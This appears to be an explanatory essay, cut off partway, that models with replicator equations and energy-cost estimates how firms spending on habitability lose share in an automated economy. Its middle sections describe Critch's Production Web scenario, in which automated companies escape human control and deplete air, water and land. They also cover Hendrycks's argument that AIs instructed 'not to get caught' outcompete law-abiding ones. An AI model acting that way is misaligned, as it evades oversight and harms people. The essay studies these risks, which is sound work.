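# How fast small environmental costs shrink an AI firm's share of a growing machine economy

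## Why a small cost might matter in a fast-growing machine economy

In a machine economy, AI systems and robots do the work, so firms can turn their output directly into more workers. Some firms, called restrained firms here, might spend part of their output on keeping the Earth fit for people, with clean air and water, a stable climate and land that still grows food. Their unrestrained rivals might put everything into expansion. The restrained firms would then grow more slowly and make up a shrinking share of the economy. Researchers who work on AI risk disagree about whether this would happen fast enough to matter.

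Suppose the two groups start with equal shares of the productive capital (the factories, robots, computers and power plants that make everything else). The unrestrained firms grow by 10% a year, while the restrained firms, which pay for habitability, grow by 9.5%. The restrained firms still hold 48.9% of the capital after ten years, and 38.8% after a century. If the unrestrained firms instead grew by 100% a year and the restrained firms by 95%, the restrained firms' growth rate would still be one-twentieth lower, but their share would fall much sooner.

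| Years passed | Restrained share, growth of 9.5% against 10% | Restrained share, growth of 95% against 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 48.9% | 43.7% |
| 50 | 44.3% | 22.0% |
| 100 | 38.8% | 7.4% |

The restrained firms grow in both columns. At 9.5% a year they are about 93 times their original size after fifty years, and their share falls only because their rivals are 117 times their own original size. The bottom right figure is somewhat doubtful, because a century of annual doublings would multiply the unrestrained firms' capital by about 10³⁰, and they might well run out of energy, materials or space long before that.

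### Growth rates, doubling times and shares

A growth rate is the percentage by which something increases in a year. Growth compounds when each year's increase also grows in later years. A firm with 100 robots and a growth rate of 10% adds 10 robots in its first year, 11 in its second and nearly 24 in its tenth.

A firm's doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. At modest growth rates, dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth gives a good estimate in years. Growth of 2% a year gives a doubling time of about 35 years, and growth of 10% gives about seven. The estimate fails for very fast growth. A firm that grows by 100% a year doubles in one year, but the shortcut gives 0.7 years.

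The restrained firms' share is their capital divided by all firms' capital, so it changes only when firms grow at different rates. If every firm grew by 9.5% a year, or every firm by 95%, all shares would stay the same. How fast the restrained firms' share shrinks therefore depends on the growth gap, which is the unrestrained firms' growth rate minus the restrained firms'. The gap is half a percentage point a year in the table's middle column and five points in the right-hand column.

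### The replicator equation

The general rule for how shares move comes from evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that biologists developed in the 1970s to study conflict between animals. In *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, Taylor and Jonker (1978) studied how the mix of strategies in a population changes when some strategies lead to faster reproduction. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund later gave the rule the name "replicator", a word they took from Richard Dawkins.

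In words, a type's share grows at the type's own growth rate minus the average growth rate of the population. In symbols, let xᵢ be the share of type i, rᵢ its growth rate, and r̄ the average of all the growth rates, with each type weighted by its share. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where the left-hand side is the speed at which the share changes. The derivation takes two steps. Each type grows exponentially at its own rate, which makes the population as a whole grow at the rate r̄. A share is a fraction with the type's size on top and the population's size underneath, and a fraction grows at the rate of its top minus the rate of its bottom.

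The two equal groups grow at 9.5% and 10% a year, an average of 9.75%, so the restrained firms grow a quarter of a percentage point slower than average. Multiplying that gap by their share, which is one half, shows that they lose an eighth of a percentage point of share per year at first. Over ten years they lose a little more than one point, in line with the table.

The equation requires only types that persist and grow at different rates, so the types need not have genes or be alive. Taylor and Jonker wrote that a successful strategy may spread because individuals have offspring who behave as they do, or because individuals switch to whatever is working, although their formal model covers only the first case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) likewise notes that the "evolution" in the theory's name can mean changes in beliefs and norms as well as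 biological change.

*Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026) applies replicator dynamics to drug companies, some of which comply with ethical rules while others cut corners. Its justification is that firms compete for capital and market share. In the model, complying firms bear the cost of compliance and receive a subsidy, while corner-cutters risk a fine from a regulator and a penalty from the public. If the fine is large enough, the ethical firms gain share.

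The equation is hard to dispute because it follows from the definition of a share. The version for constant growth rates is older than game theory, and *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (2025) traces it to the biologist R. A. Fisher. The equation can't be used to determine whether restrained firms would grow more slowly, or by how much, because that depends on technology, markets and governments.

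### The Production Web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, made the worry concrete in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many AI systems and institutions hold power and none is in charge. The central story is about what Critch calls the Production Web.

Critch's scenario begins with software that can manage a company. Firms that let it make their decisions pull ahead, and other firms have to follow. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities start trading mainly with each other, and together with robot-run manufacturers they form a web that needs no outside input. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these companies. People benefit for a while because the web sells them goods at very low prices. Those prices also protect the companies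 in court, because antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the web's facilities and cannot stop the companies. The companies then gradually use up or destroy resources that humans need and machines do not, such as arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

Critch tells the story in four versions, all of which end with the same depletion. In one, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but some countries adopt looser rules to attract them. Those countries boom, and the stricter ones either relax their rules or become less important. This version is most like the two groups of firms above, with countries in place of firms. In the fastest version, factories build more factories.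 Each takes around six hours to assemble and produces five more every day.

Critch tells four versions of the story to show that competitive pressure to produce leads to the same ending, whoever takes each step. If so, repairing or shutting down one company would not be enough. Critch proposes also reducing the pressure to a "tolerable level", and says that level still has to be worked out. An estimate of how fast restrained firms lose share would be part of the answer, but the story does not include one. Its slower versions have no growth rates, and none of the four includes the cost of protecting land, water or air. Even a reader who finds the events believable cannot tell from the story whether restrained firms would lose out within a decade or only after thousands of years.

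### Selection against costly restraint

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made a more general argument, about AI systems themselves. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three. Companies will want different systems for different jobs. Developers will build new systems by modifying or imitating old ones, so the new systems will resemble the old ones without literal reproduction. Users will adopt some systems more widely than others.

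Hendrycks argues that competition spreads AI systems with weaker constraints. One company might instruct its AI never to break the law, and another might instruct its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, plus a few other profitable things, so Hendrycks expects it generally to perform better, even if it seldom uses the extra freedom. Careful developers do not prevent this by building well-behaved systems, because less careful developers will build systems that outcompete them. Hendrycks compares the result to free markets in which very successful companies also pollute.

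The argument applies fairly easily to firms. Firms differ in what they spend on habitability, they tend to keep their policies from one year to the next, and the ones that spend less may grow faster. The argument also has the same weakness for firms as for AIs, which is that having more options helps only if nobody punishes them for it. Customers, insurers and courts may prefer to deal with an AI or firm that has limited its own options. Hendrycks acknowledges that global coordination could stop the whole process.

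A small experiment shows this kind of selection. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, had populations of twenty AI agents solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every correct answer. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones with altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions. In one market, agents paid one unit for every token (word fragment) they wrote, and there was no fine for wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% as the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. In a second market, where wrong answers were fined and tokens were free, accuracy rose to 94%. Populations with random replacement and no payments ended at 67%, so the collapse in the first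 market was not just a side effect of rewriting the instructions.

No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback. Careful working-out disappeared because it used tokens and earned nothing. Protecting habitability likewise costs firms money and earns them nothing in the Production Web. However, the experiment is a poor guide to how fast a small cost would shrink a firm's share. An agent that used 309 tokens to earn 100 units lost about 209 units a round and was bankrupt in five rounds, while a firm that gives up 1% of its output is in no such danger. The second market also shows that the same process strengthens a costly trait once somebody pays for it.

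Evidence from real AI companies is thinner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against faster rivals, and that developers have little incentive to prevent diffuse or delayed harms to third parties. Damage to air and climate fits that description. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that a company that delays a product to assess environmental harm may lose its market position. It cites earlier work by Hendrycks and colleagues for this claim, so it adds little independent support. Both sources describe only a possible disadvantage, and neither estimates how quickly a firm would lose ground.

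Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, question Hendrycks's comparison with nature. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more somebody directs it from above, as a dog breeder does when selecting for gentleness. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who are more worried, make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026) between "breeder" scenarios, where humans decide which systems reproduce, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where the environment does the selecting. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that humans will, at least at first, choose which lines of AI receive computing power. Customers, investors and governments make the equivalent choice among firms. If they favour restrained firms strongly enough, those firms will grow as fast as their rivals or faster.

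### What the disagreement turns on

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Critch that firms which only accumulate would gain on firms that also spend on other things, but would "win very, very slowly". In his example, the economy grows ten-thousandfold before the more generous saver's share falls by about half. On this view, keeping people safe and comfortable would take very little of a machine economy's output and slow growth only slightly. Taxes already move far more than that from high savers to low savers, and war can redistribute wealth faster still. Carl Shulman, who agrees with Christiano, adds that a handful of powerful governments could force a slowdown, and would want to if their own AI advisers told them that the alternative was extinction.

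Critch agrees that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run. The dispute is about the early years of a machine economy, when Critch expects firms that ignore human values to pull ahead quickly, partly because their rivals will copy or invest in them. Both sides can accept the replicator equation. They differ over the numbers that go into it and over whether two separate groups of firms are a good enough picture. The inputs that decide between them are these:

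- The starting odds and the growth gap. Odds are the restrained firms' size divided by the unrestrained firms' size, so a share of 50% means odds of 1. These two numbers and a length of time are enough to calculate a later share, if the gap stays constant.
- The restraint cost, c, which is the fraction of its output that a firm spends on protecting habitability.
- The growth penalty, p, which is the growth gap divided by the unrestrained growth rate. It is 5% in both columns of the table above. It can be smaller than c or much larger, depending on how much of their output firms reinvest and how quickly their machines wear out.
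- The doubling time, T, and the number of doublings left, N, before the unrestrained firms reach a physical limit. T sets the pace in years, and N limits how far the process can go.
- The shape of growth over time, which may be steady, may speed up as machines improve machines, or may level off as resources run short.
- The kind of competition. Customers and investors may punish a small cost far more heavily than its size suggests, or may reward it, and firms may change from one type to the other.

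## Calculating how share falls when one group grows more slowly

The restrained firms' later share is easiest to calculate from their odds, which are their share divided by everyone else's, because the logarithm of the odds falls by the same amount each year as long as the gap between the two growth rates stays constant.

### From the replicator equation to a halving time

Let u be the unrestrained firms' growth rate and v the restrained firms' lower rate. By the replicator equation, the two groups' shares grow at u − r̄ and v − r̄, where r̄ is the average rate. The odds are the restrained share divided by the unrestrained share, so they grow at the difference between the two:

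growth rate of the odds = (v − r̄) − (u − r̄) = v − u

The average drops out, and the odds shrink at a rate equal to the growth gap, g = u − v. If O₀ is the odds at the start and O the odds after t years, then

ln O = ln O₀ − gt

where ln is the natural logarithm. On a graph of ln O against time this is a straight line with a downward slope of g. A boom that adds the same amount to both growth rates does not change the slope.

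Doublings make the line easier to use. A group that grows continuously at the rate u doubles every T = ln 2 / u years, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The growth penalty p is the gap divided by u, which makes the gap equal to p × ln 2 / T. The line then becomes

O = O₀ × 2^(−pt/T)

The odds therefore halve every T/p years, and in that time the unrestrained firms double 1/p times. N doublings multiply the odds by 2^(−pN), however long each doubling takes.

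| Growth penalty, p | Rivals double every 30 years | Every year | Every month | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30,000 years | 1,000 years | 83 years | 19 years |
| 1% | 3,000 years | 100 years | 8.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 10% | 300 years | 10 years | 10 months | 10 weeks |

*Time for the restrained firms' odds to halve*

The left-hand column lists growth penalties, not restraint costs. The top row assumes more growth than is possible, because at a penalty of 0.1%, one halving takes 1,000 doublings of the unrestrained firms' capital, which would multiply it by about 10³⁰¹.

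The formula also applies to Christiano's example, in which the economy grows ten-thousandfold, or 13.3 doublings, before the more generous saver's share falls by about half. If that share is small to begin with, the formula implies a penalty of roughly 8%. Christiano's "slowly" means slowly relative to the economy's growth, so how long the loss takes depends on how fast the economy doubles. It would take 400 years if the economy doubled every 30 years, and about three months if it doubled every week.

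### A worked case

Suppose that the two groups start equal, the penalty is 5% and the unrestrained firms double every year.

After ten years the unrestrained firms have doubled ten times and are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times their original size. The restrained firms grow at 95% of that rate, so they have doubled 9.5 times and are 2^9.5 = 724 times theirs. The odds, meaning the restrained firms' size divided by the unrestrained firms' size, are 724/1,024, or 0.71. The restrained firms' share is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which is 0.71/1.71, or 41%. The odds halve every 20 years, so the share is 33% after 20 years, 15% after 50 and 3% after a century.

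The earlier comparison of 95% annual growth with 100% gave a share of 43.7% after ten years. This differs from the formula's result for a 5% penalty because the comparison added growth once a year, while the formula uses continuous growth rates. A continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, a conversion that *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) sets out for the replicator equation. Doubling every year is a continuous rate of ln 2 = 0.693, and growing 95% a year is a rate of ln 1.95 = 0.668, which is only 3.7% lower. For a continuous penalty of 5%, the restrained firms would have to grow by 93.2% a year. The two methods give closer penalties when growth is slow. For example, growing 9.5% a year instead of 10% is a continuous penalty of 4.8%. The penalties below are all continuous.

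### Many firms with different penalties

Real firms would not fall neatly into two groups. Let pᵢ be firm i's penalty relative to the fastest-growing firm, and xᵢ its starting share. After the fastest firm has doubled N times,

share of firm i = xᵢ 2^(−pᵢN) / Σⱼ xⱼ 2^(−pⱼN)

where the sum in the denominator covers every firm. *How to explore replicator equations?* (2008) points out that the replicator equation is easy to solve whenever the growth rates are known functions of time. The odds between any two firms depend only on the difference between their own penalties, however many other firms there are.

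Applying the average penalty to a mixed group exaggerates its loss of share. Suppose unrestrained firms hold half the capital, firms with a penalty of 1% hold a quarter, and firms with a penalty of 10% hold the last quarter. The restrained half has an average penalty of 5.5%. Using that average gives it 2% of the economy after 100 doublings, while the full formula gives it 20%. By then the firms with the 10% penalty have almost disappeared, and nearly all the remaining restrained capital belongs to firms that lose only 1% of their growth. This is good for habitability if those firms have found ways to protect it that barely slow their growth. If their penalty is low because they do very little, most of the protection has gone, even though a fifth of the capital still counts as restrained.

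In the very long run, the formula implies that only the fastest-growing type survives. *Selected Topics of Social Physics* (2023) draws this conclusion from the replicator equation for a society of several species. *The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) extends it to lines of AI systems that decide how many copies of themselves to run. In that model, computing capacity moves towards the lines that earn the most from it, and dominated types die out. These results don't help much in a dispute about how fast share falls, because they hold for a penalty of 0.1% as well as for one of 10%, and the smaller penalty takes a hundred times as long to cause the same loss of share.

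### Common errors

A 1% penalty means that the restrained firms' growth rate is 99% of their rivals'. People can easily misread it as a loss of one percentage point of share a year, which would take the restrained firms from 50% to zero in 50 years. If their rivals double every 30 years, the restrained firms still have 49.4% after a century. If their rivals double every week, the misreading understates the loss, because the share falls to 41% in the first year.

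Halving a group's odds cuts its share by less than half. When the odds fall from 1 to 1/2, for example, the share falls from 50% to 33%. The difference is greatest when the restrained firms dominate. At a share of 99% their odds are 99, and halving the odds lowers the share only to 98%. The share takes 6.6 halvings of the odds to fall from 99% to 50%, and another 6.6 to fall to 1%. With a penalty of 1% and annual doublings, each of those stretches lasts about 660 years. For most of the first stretch the restrained firms would seem to be holding their position, although their odds would be falling at the same rate as later. At very small shares, halving the odds very nearly halves the share.

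A firm's share can fall while the firm itself grows. The restrained firms would shrink only if the penalty were above 100%, and in the worked case their capital grows 724-fold. If they spend a fixed fraction of their output on habitability, and output keeps pace with capital, that spending also grows 724-fold. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage their rivals do by then, since the rivals will have grown 1,024-fold.

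### A check against coronavirus variants

Viruses provide a real-world test of the formula, because variants of the same virus compete for the same hosts and health agencies count the cases. In England, a coronavirus variant called B.1.177 took share from the original "wild-type" lineages, and the Alpha variant then displaced both.

*Estimating SARS-CoV-2 variant fitness and the impact of interventions in England* fitted a transmission model to weekly case counts to compare the wild type, B.1.177 and Alpha in pairs. A person with B.1.177 infected 1.14 times as many others as a person with the wild type. Alpha was 1.51 times as transmissible as B.1.177 and 1.71 times as transmissible as the wild type.

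If every infection takes about the same time to pass on, each round of infection multiplies a variant's odds by its relative transmissibility, so the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line. A lockdown that cuts everyone's contacts by the same fraction slows both variants but doesn't change their relative transmissibility.

The formula for many types predicts that growth gaps should add up, so the transmissibility ratios should multiply. Multiplying Alpha's advantage over B.1.177 by B.1.177's advantage over the wild type gives 1.51 × 1.14 = 1.72. The direct estimate of Alpha's advantage over the wild type was 1.71, with a credible interval from 1.65 to 1.77. The agreement is not fully independent evidence, because all three estimates use cases from the same epidemic. Still, the two figures could have differed if a variant's success had depended strongly on which rival it faced, as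 in rock-paper-scissors.

B.1.177's smaller advantage over the wild type, a factor of 1.14 per round of infection, builds up over time. Its share relative to the wild type rose for four months, until Alpha took over. At five days per round, four months is about 24 rounds, and 1.14 to the 24th power is about 23. A 23-fold rise in the odds would take a variant from 5% of the two lineages' combined cases to 55%. The study describes the actual rise as dramatic and concludes that it required only a modest gain in fitness. Also at five days per round, Alpha's odds against B.1.177 would have doubled about every eight days.

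These gaps are very large by economic standards. They are evidence that the shape of the formula held over several months among competitors that could not change strategy, but not that a gap between firms would stay constant for decades.

### How long luck can hide the gap

A firm that pays for habitability also has good and bad years for unrelated reasons. Suppose the difference between two firms' growth rates varies randomly around the growth gap, with a standard deviation of σ a year. This is the volatility of the difference. If each year's luck is independent of the last, good and bad years partly cancel out. After t years luck has typically moved the logarithm of the odds by σ√t, while the gap has moved it by gt. The two are equal when

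t = (σ/g)²

Luck usually matters more than the penalty until the accumulated gap in growth is as large as the typical effect of luck. If volatility is 20 percentage points, rivals double every year and the restrained firm bears a 1% penalty on its growth rate, the gap widens by 0.69 percentage points a year and takes about 830 years to reach that size. Even then, the restrained firm has roughly a one-in-six chance of having gained ground on its rival. It would take four times as long for that chance to fall to about one in forty.

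The small penalty slows the restrained firm's growth throughout this period, even though volatility makes the effect hard to detect. Without volatility, the firm's odds would halve more than eight times in 830 years.

The effect is much easier to see in a large group. Averaging over 100 pairs of firms cuts the time needed to a hundredth, or about eight years, but only if each pair's luck is independent. An energy shortage that hurt all the restrained firms together would not average out.

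### Recent growth at OpenAI and Anthropic

The volatility of growth at the leading AI companies has been far higher than 20 points. Sales at OpenAI and Anthropic show how large ordinary differences in growth can be, although the two companies are not examples of unrestrained and restrained firms, and revenue is not the same as productive capital.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in 2024, and Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025. Their combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

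Quarterly revenue gives a closer view. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's total for the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the second and third quarters. Subtracting the second quarter from the first-half total leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter. OpenAI's figures for the first two quarters come from *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, and its third-quarter figure comes from *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

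| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Anthropic revenue | Growth on previous quarter | OpenAI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | 36% | $4.7 billion | – | 55% |
| Second | $6.7 billion | 18% | $11.6 billion | 144% | 37% |
| Third | $10 billion | nearly 50% | $17 billion | 47% | 37% |

The ratio of OpenAI's share to Anthropic's more than halved between the first quarter and the second. If the two companies' combined size kept roughly quadrupling every year, as it has recently, a 1% penalty to one company's growth rate would take 50 years to halve that ratio.

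The levels in the last column are less reliable than the changes because Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI's annualized revenue in the autumn was $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by a method closer to Anthropic's. Switching to the second method would raise OpenAI's odds by as much as a 1% penalty would lower them in 24 years. The choice of method does not affect measured growth as long as partner sales stay the same fraction of the total.

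Anthropic's rise also shows that extrapolating growth rates can correctly predict a crossover and still fail soon afterward. Epoch AI, a research group, found that after reaching $1 billion of annualized revenue, Anthropic had grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI about 3.4-fold. In the terms used here, OpenAI had a growth penalty of 47%, and its odds were halving about every eight months. Epoch AI extended both trends and got a possible crossover in mid-2026, but warned that this was an aggressive way to forecast and that Anthropic had already slowed to sevenfold growth a year. Anthropic's quarterly revenue did pass OpenAI's in the second quarter. By the third quarter, however, OpenAI was growing slightly faster than Anthropic. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's growth then stalled, with annualized revenue of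 $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier.

Anthropic grew 126 percentage points faster than OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026 and about two points slower in the third. Two quarters are far too few to measure volatility, but a swing that large suggests roughly 100 percentage points a year. If that volatility persisted while both firms kept quadrupling every year, chance would affect their relative size more than a 1% penalty on one firm's growth rate would for about 5,000 years.

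## Estimating what it costs to keep the Earth habitable

Estimating the growth penalty requires working out what restrained firms would buy, build or leave alone. They would have to use energy that does not overheat the planet, keep poisons out of air and water, limit the heat their machines give off, and leave enough land and fresh water for people and the plants and animals people depend on.

These costs affect growth in different ways. A running expense, such as the limestone that power stations use to remove sulphur from smoke, uses up a fraction of each year's output and belongs in the restraint cost, c. A slower machine needs more capital to do the same work, so it lowers the growth rate directly. A forgone resource, such as an uncleared forest, has no effect on growth until the firm would otherwise have used it, after which it limits how many more times the firm can double.

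| Requirement | Main form of the cost | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean energy | Slower machine: more capital per unit of energy | Growth penalty, p |
| Pollution control | Running expense, plus some extra equipment | Restraint cost, c, and p |
| Limit on waste heat | Resource forgone | Doublings left, N |
| Land and water left alone | Resource forgone, plus longer power lines and pipes | N and p |

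Each item should count only once, so if an estimate of p already includes the extra capital in a solar farm, that capital should not appear again in c. The cost also depends on what the unrestrained firms use instead, so it can change even when the restrained firms do nothing differently.

### Binder's calculation for clean energy

The most detailed estimate is for energy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it reinvested everything. He estimated a growth rate of 0.79 a year with today's mix of fuels and factories running around the clock, which means the economy would double in under eleven months.

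Binder then replaced all fossil-fuelled generation with solar, wind, nuclear power and batteries. Using US cost benchmarks, Binder split the construction cost of each technology into things that other industries make, such as electronics for solar modules and metal for wind towers. Binder also replaced the fossil fuels that every other industry burns with electricity, at one unit of electricity for every three of fuel, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. This raised total demand for electricity by 42%. In a separate run, Binder kept fossil fuels but made oil and gas extraction need five times as much capital, as it might once the easy deposits were gone.

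| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Penalty against cheap fossil fuels | Penalty against depleted fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | – | – |
| Fossil fuels, oil and gas five times costlier | 0.58 | – | – |
| Nuclear, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 37% | 14% |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 43% | 22% |

The penalty for solar against cheap fossil fuels, for example, is (0.79 − 0.45)/0.79, or 43%. The restrained firms' odds would halve about every two years at that penalty, and about every nine years at the penalty for nuclear power against depleted fossil fuels. Even the smallest penalty in the table is well above the 8% implied by Christiano's savings example.

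### Why capital-hungry power slows growth

These penalties are larger than one might expect, given how cheap solar power has become, because a fast-growing economy pays far more for capital than an ordinary investor does.

Two hypothetical power plants have the same output. The gas plant costs 1 unit of capital and burns 0.3 units' worth of fuel a year. The solar farm costs 3 units of capital and needs no fuel. Ignoring wear, an investor who borrows at 5% pays 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35 a year for gas and 0.15 for solar, and so builds the solar farm. But in an economy that grows at 0.79 a year, capital spent on a power plant could have gone into robots and factories that grow at that rate. Counting that lost growth, the yearly cost is 0.79 + 0.30 = 1.09 for gas and 3 × 0.79 = 2.37 for solar. The two plants cost the same when the economy grows at 0.15 a year, and above that rate the gas plant is cheaper.

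The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* measures the same effect as a payback time, the time an industry's capital needs to produce enough to replace itself, including everything it takes from other industries. Electricity generation has a payback time of about 30 days with today's mix of power plants, and 1.6 years when the economy runs on electricity from today's solar panels. No economy can grow faster than one divided by the payback time of any industry it needs, so the solar economy cannot grow faster than 0.64 a year, and its actual maximum is 0.48.

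The fossil-fuelled economy in that comparison grows at 1.15 a year, which puts the penalty for solar at 58%. It grows that fast because Binder had by then removed capital that exists only to serve human workers. The third part of the series found that most of the saving came from offices and shops. Cutting waste outside the energy supply helps a fossil-fuelled economy a great deal but a solar economy much less, because energy limits the solar economy's growth. If robots make factories leaner before anyone improves solar farms, the penalty for solar will rise.

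### How the penalty changes over time

Binder repeated the calculation with US government projections of what each technology will cost. These are the resulting penalties against fossil fuels at today's costs:

| Power source | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 53% | 43% | 38% |
| Nuclear | 39% | 37% | 35% |
| Wind | 28% | 18% | 15% |
| Solar without storage | 23% | 14% | 6% |

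Most of the penalty for solar comes from the batteries. By 2035, a solar economy with batteries would still be 38% slower than a fossil-fuelled one, but only 6% slower if it needed no storage. Nuclear power barely improves over the same period.

Depletion also narrows the gap, by slowing the fossil-fuelled economy. When oil and gas need ten times as much capital as today, that economy grows at only 0.41 a year, slower than one powered by either nuclear or solar with batteries. Interpolating between Binder's results suggests that nuclear power would allow faster growth once oil and gas needed about seven times today's capital, and solar once they needed about nine times. Firms that cared only about growth would then stop burning oil and gas.

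Binder estimates that building an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil. If cheap fuel lasted for just those two doublings, a 43% penalty would multiply the restrained firms' odds by 2^(−0.86), or 0.55. If they started with half the economy, their share would fall to a little over 35%. That is a serious loss, but it would grow no further if clean power then caught up.

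The period of cheap fuel could last longer. Binder estimates that natural gas would not run short until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and that coal would last far beyond that. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* pointed out that companies already turn coal and gas into oil commercially, so running out of oil would matter less. The machine economy would also start as a small part of the world economy, so it could double several times before using much of the remaining fuel. Coal matters most for habitability, because the ground holds enough of it to cause a climate catastrophe if firms burned it.

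The fourth part of the series describes a possible future solar panel, a thin plastic film built to last one year instead of 25. Robots would unroll it across the ground like the sheeting farmers use to suppress weeds. With iron-air batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, the system would within about ten days generate as much energy as it took to make. Allowing for delays and for the factories that make the panels, the system could double in a little over two weeks. Energy would then hardly limit growth. Binder found that completely free energy would raise the fossil-fuelled economy's growth from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, so firms with the new panels might well outgrow firms that still used today's fossil-fuel plants.

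The design needs a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet make at scale, and Binder allowed for decades of engineering advances. Even with very cheap clean energy from these systems, a firm could still make the Earth harder to live on. Enough of them to supply today's world energy use would contain about 1.1 million tonnes of lead, in equipment that wears out after a year, and would cover ground where something else could have grown.

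### Limits of the one-technology grid

In each of Binder's runs, a single technology replaces the whole grid. A real grid would mix sources, which could lower the penalty. Wind often blows at night, and nuclear plants could cover still, dark weeks, so firms might need fewer batteries. The runs also omit gas plants that capture their carbon dioxide, and these plants might grow faster than nuclear or solar.

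The model also leaves out extra transmission lines and backup plants, which makes clean power look better than it is. Four hours of storage cannot power a factory through a winter night. A reader raised the storage problem in the comments, and Binder agreed. The 0.45 for solar with batteries is therefore too high for an economy that relies only on them.

A firm could save on batteries by working only in daylight, but its factories would then stand idle for much of the day. In Binder's model, a fossil-fuelled economy that keeps today's working hours and slack grows at 0.56 a year instead of 0.79. Much of that lost growth would remain lost even if solar power were free.

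These errors do not obviously cancel, so 43% is only a rough estimate. The results do support the weaker claim that, with technology expected around 2030 and rivals free to burn cheap fuel, using clean energy would lower the growth rate of an economy by tens of per cent if it were expanding as fast as it could.

### What clean power adds to the cost of a data centre

Current prices give a smaller figure. S&P Global (2026) estimated that electricity for a large data centre in Texas would cost $61 per megawatt-hour from a new gas plant and $130 from solar panels and batteries, before any tax credits. Solar and batteries would also need more than twice as much capital. Mitchell and Butterworth, in *Data centre power costs are higher for firmed renewables than gas-based power*, likewise found that new gas plants were cheaper than renewables with enough backup to supply steady power.

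Data centres spend most of their money on things other than power, especially chips. According to Rabobank's *The sprint*, power makes up 10% to 15% of the total cost of owning one. If that share is based on gas power at S&P Global's price, the premium of $69 per megawatt-hour for switching to solar and batteries would raise the total cost by 11% to 17%. If it is based on grid power, which Rabobank prices at $90 to $95 per megawatt-hour, the same premium would add only 7% to 11%.

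Companies already pay premiums of this size for speed. In the United States, connecting a data centre to the grid takes three to seven years but building one takes only one or two, so developers are planning their own power plants. Rabobank puts the cost of on-site power at $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, $5 to $75 more than grid power. Gas accounts for over 80% of the planned capacity. AI companies could evidently afford the extra $69 for clean power, but unlike opening a data centre years earlier, cleaner air brings them no revenue.

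A 7% to 17% rise in costs is compatible with a 43% loss of growth, though it is much smaller. Data centres spend unusually little on energy, and they make up only about 0.5% of output in Binder's growing economy, which consists mostly of construction, machinery and metals. S&P Global's prices also spread the cost of equipment over many years at roughly today's financing costs. If the money could instead go into a robot factory that doubled every year, solar panels and batteries would look far more expensive.

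### Pollution, delays, land and heat

Binder's penalties cover energy but leave out most of the other requirements. However, the baseline growth rate of 0.79 already includes some pollution control, because the US tables record what American plants bought in 2017, including the filters and water treatment they needed to comply with American environmental law. Unrestrained firms that scrapped this equipment would grow somewhat faster than 0.79, so the true penalties would be somewhat larger.

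Today's pollution controls would not be enough for a much larger economy. To keep total pollution constant, firms would have to halve their pollution per unit of output each time output doubled. After ten doublings, each tonne of steel could cause only about a thousandth of the pollution it causes now. The last traces of pollution are usually the most expensive to remove, so c would probably rise as the economy grew unless cleaner processes replaced the dirty ones altogether.

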